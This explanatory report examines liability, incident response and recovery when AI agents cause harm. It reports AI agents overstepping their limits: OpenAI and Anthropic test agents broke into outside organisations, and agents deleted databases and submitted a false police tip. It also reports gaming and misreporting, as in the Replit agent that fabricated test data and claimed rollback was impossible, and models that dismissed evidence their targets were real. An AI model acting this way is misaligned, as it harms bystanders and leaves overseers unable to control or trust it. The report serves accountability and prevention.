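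Many people would still like to punish the machine. Gabriel Lima and colleagues ran two studies with 3,559 participants in total for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, although they did not think the agents had mental states or that punishment would deter them or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents have assets, which an agent would need to pay a fine or compensate a victim. The studies support Danaher's claim that people look for someone to punish even when punishment makes little sense. But the participants judged imagined cases and had not been hurt themselves, so the results are weak evidence of what real victims want.

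### Apologies restore some trust

Companies can make a robot or chatbot apologise, and researchers have tested whether this works. Most of these experiments measure trust, usually by asking people how much they trust the machine or observing whether they rely on it again.

- In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette and colleagues put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises restored trust if the robot gave them when it next asked people to follow it. They did not work immediately after the mistake.
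- For *"I Don't Believe You"* (2019), Sarah Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise. The robot then either apologised or denied what it had done. Players retaliated most when the broken promise looked dishonest and the robot denied it.
- Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. They compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Denials worked worst, and the other three performed about equally well. After repeated mistakes, none of the four fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in people's eyes.

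An honest acknowledgment therefore seems better than a denial, but its effect weakens if the failures continue. The experiments took place in games, simulations and simple shared tasks, so they may not predict how someone who has lost a business or a relative would react.

They also measured trust rather than repair. A participant who follows the evacuation robot again has regained trust in it but has received nothing for any harm. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent may never have trusted it or want to, but may still need money or restored data. Restored trust can be dangerous if nobody has fixed the fault, because people then rely on a system that is likely to fail again. A company's apology is different if the company accepts responsibility and pays, because others can hold it to what it has accepted.

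### Following responsibility along the supply chain

Building and running an agent usually involves several organisations. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic built the model, another company built a coding tool with it, PocketOS used the tool, and a cloud provider stored the data. Brinsa distinguishes three layers of control. The developer sets the agent's standing instructions and decides whether it must ask for confirmation. The deployer gives it credentials and limits. The user makes the immediate request.

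All three layers can contribute to a single failure. In one of Brinsa's examples, an employee asks an agent to handle a customer complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent emails out private information. The employee's request was harmless, so it explains little about the leak.

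*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how the chain of companies behind an AI system affects the chances of a remedy. A deployer may blame the model, while the model's developer blames the deployer for integrating it badly. The injured person may go from one support desk to another without result. Smaller companies have similar trouble, because a dominant model provider can impose contract terms that disclaim responsibility and leave them to absorb the loss.

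Hopkins and colleagues sort responses to harm into four types. Recourse stops the harm, reparation compensates for it, and prevention acts before harm occurs. The fourth is repair, which they use more narrowly than usual to mean restitution. Someone, not necessarily the party responsible, has to recognise the harm before any of these can begin.

Redress then depends on two conditions. The first is consensus, meaning that the necessary parties agree to a remedy or someone compels them to accept it. The second is achievability, meaning that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible. Moffatt's refund was achievable from the start, but there was no consensus until a tribunal ordered it. If a database has been deleted, everyone may agree that the owner should have the data back, but there may be no copy left.

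Hopkins and colleagues apply the two conditions to an invented case in healthcare. One company supplies hospitals with software that transcribes doctors' speech. An update improves the software overall but makes it worse at transcribing some medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patients' electronic records. A second company's model uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Because of the errors, the model begins to miss some high-risk patients. Hospitals respond too slowly to some of them, and several hospitals drop the model, so its maker loses business because of an update by a company it may never have heard of.

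The prospects for redress depend on who owns the parts of the chain:

| Ownership | Stopping the harm | Fixing the cause | Obtaining compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns the whole chain | Hospitals can't easily reject one feature or switch supplier | The company can fix its own system, but on its own priorities | It has little reason to admit fault and may blame the hospital |
| One company owns the AI models, and another runs the records system | Hospitals may have to give up a whole bundle of products | The records company may notice the harmful update and press for a fix | The model company has little reason to pay if hospitals lack alternatives |
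| Many independent companies | Hospitals can switch, but a new sepsis model may read the same faulty records | Companies may not know of one another | A lawsuit is fairly simple if the hospital can identify the company at fault and explain the error |

Breaking up a large company would give hospitals more choice but could make the fault harder to find, so it would not solve the problem by itself. This comparison is based on an imagined case, not on evidence from real markets.

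The case also blurs the difference between correcting a fault and remedying the harm it caused. Hopkins and colleagues count an improvement to the transcription software as a form of repair. That improvement may restore the sepsis company's product but does nothing for a patient whose treatment came too late. Of those affected, that patient is the furthest removed from the company that made the faulty update and probably has no contract with it.

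### Finding out whose agent it was

All of this assumes that the injured party can find at least one company in the chain. A business that an unknown agent has flooded with requests may see only a stream of traffic. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), propose shared technical systems that would connect an agent's actions to the people behind it. Three of their tools matter most here:

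- Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold to account. A trusted body could check who the operator is and issue a credential for the agent to present.
- Certification lets a trusted party vouch for facts about an agent, such as what it is able to do.
- An agent identifier distinguishes one running agent from another, much as a registration number distinguishes two cars of the same model.

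If the flooded business accepted only agents with such credentials, it could report the identifier, and the body that issued the credential could find the operator. The issuer could keep the operator's name private until someone reported harm.

The Linux Foundation launched a project of this kind, the Agent Name Service, on 10 November 2026. Lopez (2026) explains in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that it aims to do for agents what the Domain Name System does for websites. The Domain Name System connects a site's name to its internet address and, together with security certificates, helps visitors check who is behind the site, though imperfectly. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, hopes that a similar system will let people trace an agent to whoever launched it and apply the law of the right place.

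Lopez also notes that California knew whom to sue in November 2026 over the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. An agent with no owner would leave nobody to sue.

Identifiers have other limits. Malicious operators will avoid them unless websites and other services turn away agents that have none. An agent may also act with someone else's credentials. The PocketOS agent used a token for the company's own cloud account, so the deletion could have looked to the cloud provider like an ordinary instruction from PocketOS. Even when an identifier shows who ran an agent, it does not show who was at fault. PocketOS knew which agent had deleted its data, but that did not settle how much responsibility each company involved bore.

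### California bars one defence

Some governments do not let companies blame the agent. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section was enacted by the bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

Lawmakers were acting early. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for a vote, found no case in which the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously had succeeded. Its only example of someone trying the defence was Air Canada, and that example depends on the tribunal member's interpretation of the airline's argument.

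The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". If a car rental business sued PocketOS in California over lost bookings, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that Cursor had acted alone. But the section would still let PocketOS dispute whether it caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable, and argue that someone else, such as the cloud provider, was partly at fault.

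TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, industry groups that opposed the bill, feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still argue.

Those arguments bring back part of Matthias's problem. A company can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it can still argue that nobody could have known the agent would. Californians are generally liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and it is hard to show that someone should have guarded against a danger they could not foresee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316* (2025) that courts may struggle with foreseeability and blame when AI behaves unpredictably.

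### The FTC chairman's hammer

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, rejected the idea of rogue agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes the remarks. Ferguson promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", or talking about agents as if they had wills and desires. Ferguson said that AI companies had announced that agents broke loose, but that audit trails showed "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". Ferguson compared an agent to a hammer and said that the person who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

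The comparison to a hammer is too simple for PocketOS, whose agent broke its written rules, looked for a key in an unrelated file, and did something nobody had requested. But Ferguson's conclusion does not depend on the claim about instructions because, as Brinsa notes, the agent used only access that people had given it.

It is less clear whom Ferguson would call the wielder when the developer and deployer are different companies. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that a company is liable for others' misuse of its product only if it knows or has reason to know that they will misuse it. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, noting that its complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive material or had reason to know that its users would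 break the law (Holland & Knight, 2026). On this reasoning, a developer that tests its own agents is clearly responsible for them, but one that sells a general-purpose model may have a defence when a customer's agent causes harm.

Ferguson's remarks describe how he, as chairman, intends to enforce existing law, and they do not bind courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers agents that operated outside their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. Such logs could also help an injured person prove a claim, but only if the company has to disclose them.

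The White House took a similar position in October 2026. Its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules.

Existing law may not be enough, because the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a company's computers without being told to, prosecutors may have no one whose intent they can prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

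Two proposals in Congress would address this differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so an injured person would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen what the agent did.

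## What should a developer do first, and what did OpenAI and Anthropic do in 2026?

Courts may take years to decide who is liable for what an AI agent did, but a quick response can still limit the harm. A company can replace a stolen password only after it learns of the theft. The agent's developer often has the fullest record of what happened and may be the only one who knows whom to warn.

OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this problem in 2026, when AI models taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of outside organisations. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

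### A sequence for the first response

An early plan for such emergencies came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*. The title refers to the restrictions a developer can place on a model already in use, from blocking certain users to shutting the model down. The plan has four stages, adapted from cybersecurity:

- Preparation means identifying threats, deciding what will trigger a response and who can order it, and arranging alternatives for customers who would suffer if the model went offline.
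- Monitoring and analysis means watching how the model behaves and passing worrying cases to people with the authority to act.
- Execution means restricting or shutting down the model, alerting the authorities and telling customers.
- Recovery and follow-up means restoring service safely, finding the root cause and using the lessons to improve the other stages.

The plan is now partly out of date. It was written for models that customers were using, but the 2026 intrusions happened during tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for its case. The plan also mentions remedies only briefly and only for customers, but the organisations that the models entered were bystanders.

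A first response that includes bystanders needs six steps, most of which belong to the execution stage:

1. Stop the activity. Pause the agent and any other copies that might do the same thing, and cancel the passwords and keys it has obtained.
2. Preserve the records. Copy logs, transcripts and affected files before wiping or rebuilding any machine.
3. Find everyone affected, including people who have no contract with the developer. Check the agent's earlier work as well as the task that raised the alarm.
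4. Notify them directly. Tell them what the agent did and when, which data or accounts it reached, what they should do now and whom to contact.
5. Disclose the incident publicly. This can reach people the developer failed to identify, and it prompts other companies to check their own systems.
6. Bring in outside investigators who can test the developer's account, including its list of who was harmed.

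The steps overlap, and some laws set deadlines for reporting. The developer should not wait to understand the cause before notifying victims, because a victim can replace a stolen password without knowing why the agent took it.

### OpenAI missed chances to stop

OpenAI had several warnings before its models reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity during a test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and fixed the weakness they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.

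According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the source for much of this chronology, the leaders handling the July problem did not yet understand how significant the agents' actions were. They repaired the service and restarted the agents that had attacked it. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
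| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the models also used accounts on four other services |
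| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the active tests and, on 20 July, blocked anyone from running that test again. Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A developer that keeps a current list of where each model is running could find and shut down every copy faster.

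O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that developers consider how widely to share the power to stop a model, citing the cord that any worker on Toyota's production lines could pull to pause work. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, if the alert had counted among the most severe.

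### Saved files connected the two investigations

The second step, preserving records, helped OpenAI discover whom it had harmed. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an account that the agents had used on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same intrusion and had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account the agents had used.

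By then, Hugging Face had done much of the emergency work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Decoder notes that it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, promised to contact affected parties directly, and apologised for any disruption.

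When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, its requests were blocked by the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for cybersecurity work. This was useful, but it came after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion.

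### Notices to other organisations

The attack also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. In an update to its original statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, with credentials already exposed on the internet. They had used a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of the services directly.

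The update did not name the services or mention notifying the people whose accounts the models had used. There may be good reasons not to name a victim, since publicity can attract other attackers. But unless the service contacts them, account holders cannot tell from such a statement that they need to change their passwords. A developer could ask each service to pass on a notice and confirm that it has done so.

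In its later technical report, OpenAI named Modal, a cloud computing company, and explained that an agent had taken over an application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI referred to another service only as "Organization 1" and said it had found no evidence of harm there beyond the use of one account.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also invited two staff members from the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

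The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, along with messages the agents had sent one another, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, so they were not relying only on OpenAI's own summary. They concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that about 95% of them ran on the unreleased research model.

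Even so, the inquiry left out the matters most relevant to repair. It addressed seven agreed questions about the models and their behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. It did not cover the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, or OpenAI's plans to put things right. So the investigators did not check whether OpenAI had found every victim or what the victims had lost.

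OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators reported that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted in the text. One of those redactions covered how the company had trained and used the main model. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used its free computing credits.

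Another weakness was that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, because the transcripts were too long to read in full. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues argue that such a large inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. More time, or a model from another developer, might have reduced the problem.

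Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found other gaps in OpenAI's report, which left out the exact instructions the agents had received and contained no code. Hugging Face's account included code and evidence from its systems.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the full records of its agents' actions so that researchers could study them, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

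OpenAI only partly met the request for records. It showed the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts and published short extracts in August, but Delangue had wanted a record that any researcher could examine. Publishing the full records would be risky because they describe working attacks. A company could reduce the risk by giving the victim the complete records and publishing an edited version.

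The computing power was meant to help a whole community defend itself, not to cover what the intrusion had cost Hugging Face, so it would not have been compensation in the ordinary sense. Under the UN principles on reparation, it would probably be closer to preventing a repetition. OpenAI's account of 26 August set out its next steps on security, training and incident response, but included no payment or computing power for Hugging Face.

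OpenAI was not obliged to accept Delangue's demands, which were not a lawsuit. OpenAI and Hugging Face kept cooperating, at least in public. In the statement of 21 July, Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI thanked Hugging Face but did not apologise.

### California asks for changes and profits

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

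Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance. In law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public safety, so the claim does not depend on what Hugging Face lost. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. Those profits may be hard to identify, since the model mainly responsible was never for sale.

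California's lawsuit may depend largely on whether OpenAI could have expected the attack. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI's technical report attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But the same report contains useful evidence for California, because it describes alerts in June and July that did not lead OpenAI to keep the tests stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. However, a warning that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI does not prove that anyone should have foreseen an attack on another company.

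OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they do not establish whether OpenAI took enough care.

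The lawsuit may also lead other developers to publish less, for fear that their reports will be used as evidence against them. According to Boone, Bonta cites problems with supervising AI agents that OpenAI itself had reported in October. In July, though, OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating.

Neither of Bonta's requests would necessarily help Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models had attacked. Changes at OpenAI might protect others, and any profits it surrendered might not go to Hugging Face.

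### Anthropic searched its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July Anthropic began reviewing records of 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

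By then, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to contact the third. The earliest incidents dated from April, so a victim could have gone about three months without knowing. Notifying these organisations was a useful part of repair, because they could not secure their systems against an intrusion they had not detected.

In one of the incidents, harmful software from Claude also ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company that Anthropic counted among the three victims. Anthropic notified the website that had hosted the software, but its July account does not state whether anyone contacted the owners of the other 14 systems. In a later report, Anthropic wrote that it had notified all affected parties, but it did not list them.

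That later report also revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first search had missed it by overlooking a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR to review. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore improved the search for victims before the investigation was complete.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but it does not rule out less serious ones, and Anthropic relied on its own model to review the flagged transcripts.

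In July, Anthropic described the most serious incident as access to a database with several hundred rows of data. The later report also says that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people described in that data are affected too, though they may have no connection with Anthropic, and the organisation that lost records may need help restoring them.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the cause. It had first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The models had written in their reasoning that they thought their targets were part of a simulation. Further tests suggested that they had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.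 The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's confession.

Anthropic still had good reason not to wait before disclosing. The victims needed the warning in July and could act on it without knowing what the models had believed. But an early account should separate what the agent did from guesses about why, and the developer should correct the account prominently if new evidence shows it was wrong.

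METR's agreement with Anthropic was broader than its first inquiry at OpenAI. It was to last eight weeks, could be extended, and allowed employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In another Anthropic incident, which involved no break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

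The tip had been marked as spam, which probably limited the harm. If detectives had believed it, they could have wasted time or suspected an innocent person. In a case like this, the developer should first notify whoever might act on the false information, and include enough detail for them to find and withdraw it.

### How far each company got

The ratings below compare the two responses on the four goals of repair. They are judgements based on public information, and private agreements could change them.

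| Goal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Strong once it knew. It accepted that its models were responsible within a day of making the link, but Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion first. | Mixed. It found and disclosed the break-ins itself, but months after the earliest ones. It also took two months to detect and report the false tip. |
| Attribution | Partial. It identified the models and published a detailed report, but the outside inquiry did not examine the extent of the harm. | Partial. It identified the models and corrected its first explanation, and it agreed to a broader outside investigation. |
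| Remedy | Weak. It gave Hugging Face technical help and access to its models, but had not agreed to the request for computing power by 27 July. | Weak. It said it was working with two victims to fix the damage, but gave few details. |
| Reform | Substantial but unproven. It paused some training, expanded monitoring and changed its rules for stopping tests. | Substantial but unproven. It paused tests and some training, and moved staff to security work. |

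Both companies accepted major disruption to prevent another incident. OpenAI's largest planned training run of its kind was still on hold in late August, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The public record shows much less being done for the organisations already harmed.

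A developer could offer some remedies without waiting for a lawsuit. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and pay for forensic specialists, and the organisation whose records Claude deleted may have had to restore them. The victims could send the developer an itemised bill. OpenAI's statement of 21 July and Anthropic's of 30 July described cooperation with the victims, but neither offered to pay these costs.

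## Can the agent's actions be undone and the system corrected?

Undoing an agent's action usually depends on what someone prepared before the agent acted. If an agent deletes an organisation's records, for example, the organisation can recover them only if a copy survives. Correcting the agent is a separate task. A developer may restore an older version of the model, retrain it or withdraw it, and a regulator may order the company to delete it.

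### Ways to take back an action

Most methods for reversing an agent's actions come from databases and other older software:

- A log records what the agent did and, ideally, what the data looked like before. It shows what to reverse but restores nothing by itself.
- A snapshot is a saved copy of files or a database at one moment. Restoring it brings back that moment and wipes out whatever has changed since.
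- Delayed execution holds an action for a while before it takes effect. An email program may wait 30 seconds before sending a message, for example.
- A compensating transaction is a second action that cancels the first, such as a refund after a charge. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed this for long database jobs in *Sagas* (1987). Each step has a matching cancellation, and if the job fails halfway, the system runs the cancellations in reverse order.

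In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of "undo" to language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check an agent's code beforehand. An agent could therefore act first and let a person review the result, as long as the person could reverse the action.

The GoEx software can undo an agent's actions in two ways. With reversal, a language model writes a command to undo the original, and GoEx tests both commands on a miniature copy of the database. With versioning, the database leaves a change unfinished until the user confirms it, or a version-control system keeps the old files. Versioning gives a firmer guarantee that the change can be undone, but it is slower and can make other users wait. Reversal avoids the wait but relies on the model to write the right command.

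Some actions can't be reversed, so GoEx also has "damage confinement", which limits in advance what an agent can reach. For example, an assistant that can read email but not send it can't send a confidential message to the wrong person. GoEx implemented this crudely, choosing which services an agent could use by looking for their names in the user's request. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often undoing works.

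Later systems plan recovery in more detail. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task. STRATUS has a dedicated undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if the situation gets worse. *POLAR*'s own method works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before approving the action.

### One agent, five mistakes

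Suppose a furniture shop's agent misreads its instructions. It changes a customer's delivery address, deletes the storage volume (a virtual disk) that holds the order database, pays an invoice the shop was disputing, emails the client list to a competitor, and announces a sale the shop isn't holding.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state. Whoever is responsible for the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

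| Action | What the shop can do | What it needed beforehand | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a record | Reverse it | The old address and permission to restore it | A delivery that has already gone to the wrong place |
| Deletes a storage volume | Reverse it, if a copy survives | A delay before permanent deletion, or a backup stored elsewhere | Orders placed since the last backup, and time offline |
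| Pays an invoice | Offset it with a refund | A delay before payment, or a supplier willing to return the money | Fees, and a weaker position in the dispute |
| Emails the client list | Only mitigate it, by asking the competitor to delete the list and warning clients | A delay before sending, or no access to outgoing email | The competitor's knowledge of the clients |
| Posts in public | Only mitigate it, by deleting the post and publishing a correction | Human approval before posting | Copies of the post, and customers who came for the sale |

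The same kind of action can belong in different rows, depending on its content. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a sent email as an action the agent can offset with a correction. That works if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained the client list, because the competitor would still know what was on it. Waghmare and Sufi count deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

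Undoing an agent's action can cause new losses, even when the action looks easy to reverse. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the second person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved, edited and current files removed only the agent's change. If both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The shop could likewise lose this morning's orders by restoring yesterday's database.

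Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible in their draft ratings. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of AI, only 75 of 148 new ratings matched the draft, and in most of the others the tool's actions were rated harder to reverse than in the draft.

### Two customers who got their data back

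In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a customer who runs the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. The agent also produced fake data and test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry.

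The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) also reported that the data was recovered, but said Lemkin did it manually. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback feature covered database changes. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable. The software writer Vanlightly considers it lucky that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice.

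SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He also announced corrections, including automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A refund returns what a customer paid for the product, which may be much less than what the customer lost by using it.

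A Cursor agent erased the database of PocketOS, a car rental software company. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Crane had created the access token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage.

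On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the cloud provider, Railway, still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data, and Crane contacted lawyers.

By Sunday, Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the company kept separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who had not set up their own. The deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable, but a copy still existed.

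Good Morning America (2026) reported that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. PocketOS had gone without its data for about two days. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of finding the deletion, so the delay came largely from having no quick way to reach someone who could restore the data.

Railway also corrected its own system. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those commands and to the backups. With that delay in place, PocketOS could probably have undone the deletion itself.

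Neither company's recovery covered everything. Abdelwahab's account of Railway's response mentions no payment for the lost weekend, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The rental businesses had done hours of emergency work because of a tool they did not use, which shows that people who depend on data can still suffer a loss when all of it is restored.

### How often recovery works

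Few researchers have measured recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 covered rollback and none measured how well systems recovered. It called for tests that record how often recovery succeeds, how much data is lost and what recovery costs.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured one kind of recovery. Suppose an agent charges a customer and the payment goes through, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice. The researchers ran 12 simulated business tasks with and without this fault, and counted a recovery only if the agent finished the task without missing or repeating an action.

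Two small open models completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a fault occurred in a task the model could otherwise complete, it recovered 47% of the time, averaged over three recovery methods. More capable models did not solve the problem. Retrying alone worked in 21% of cases with the commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

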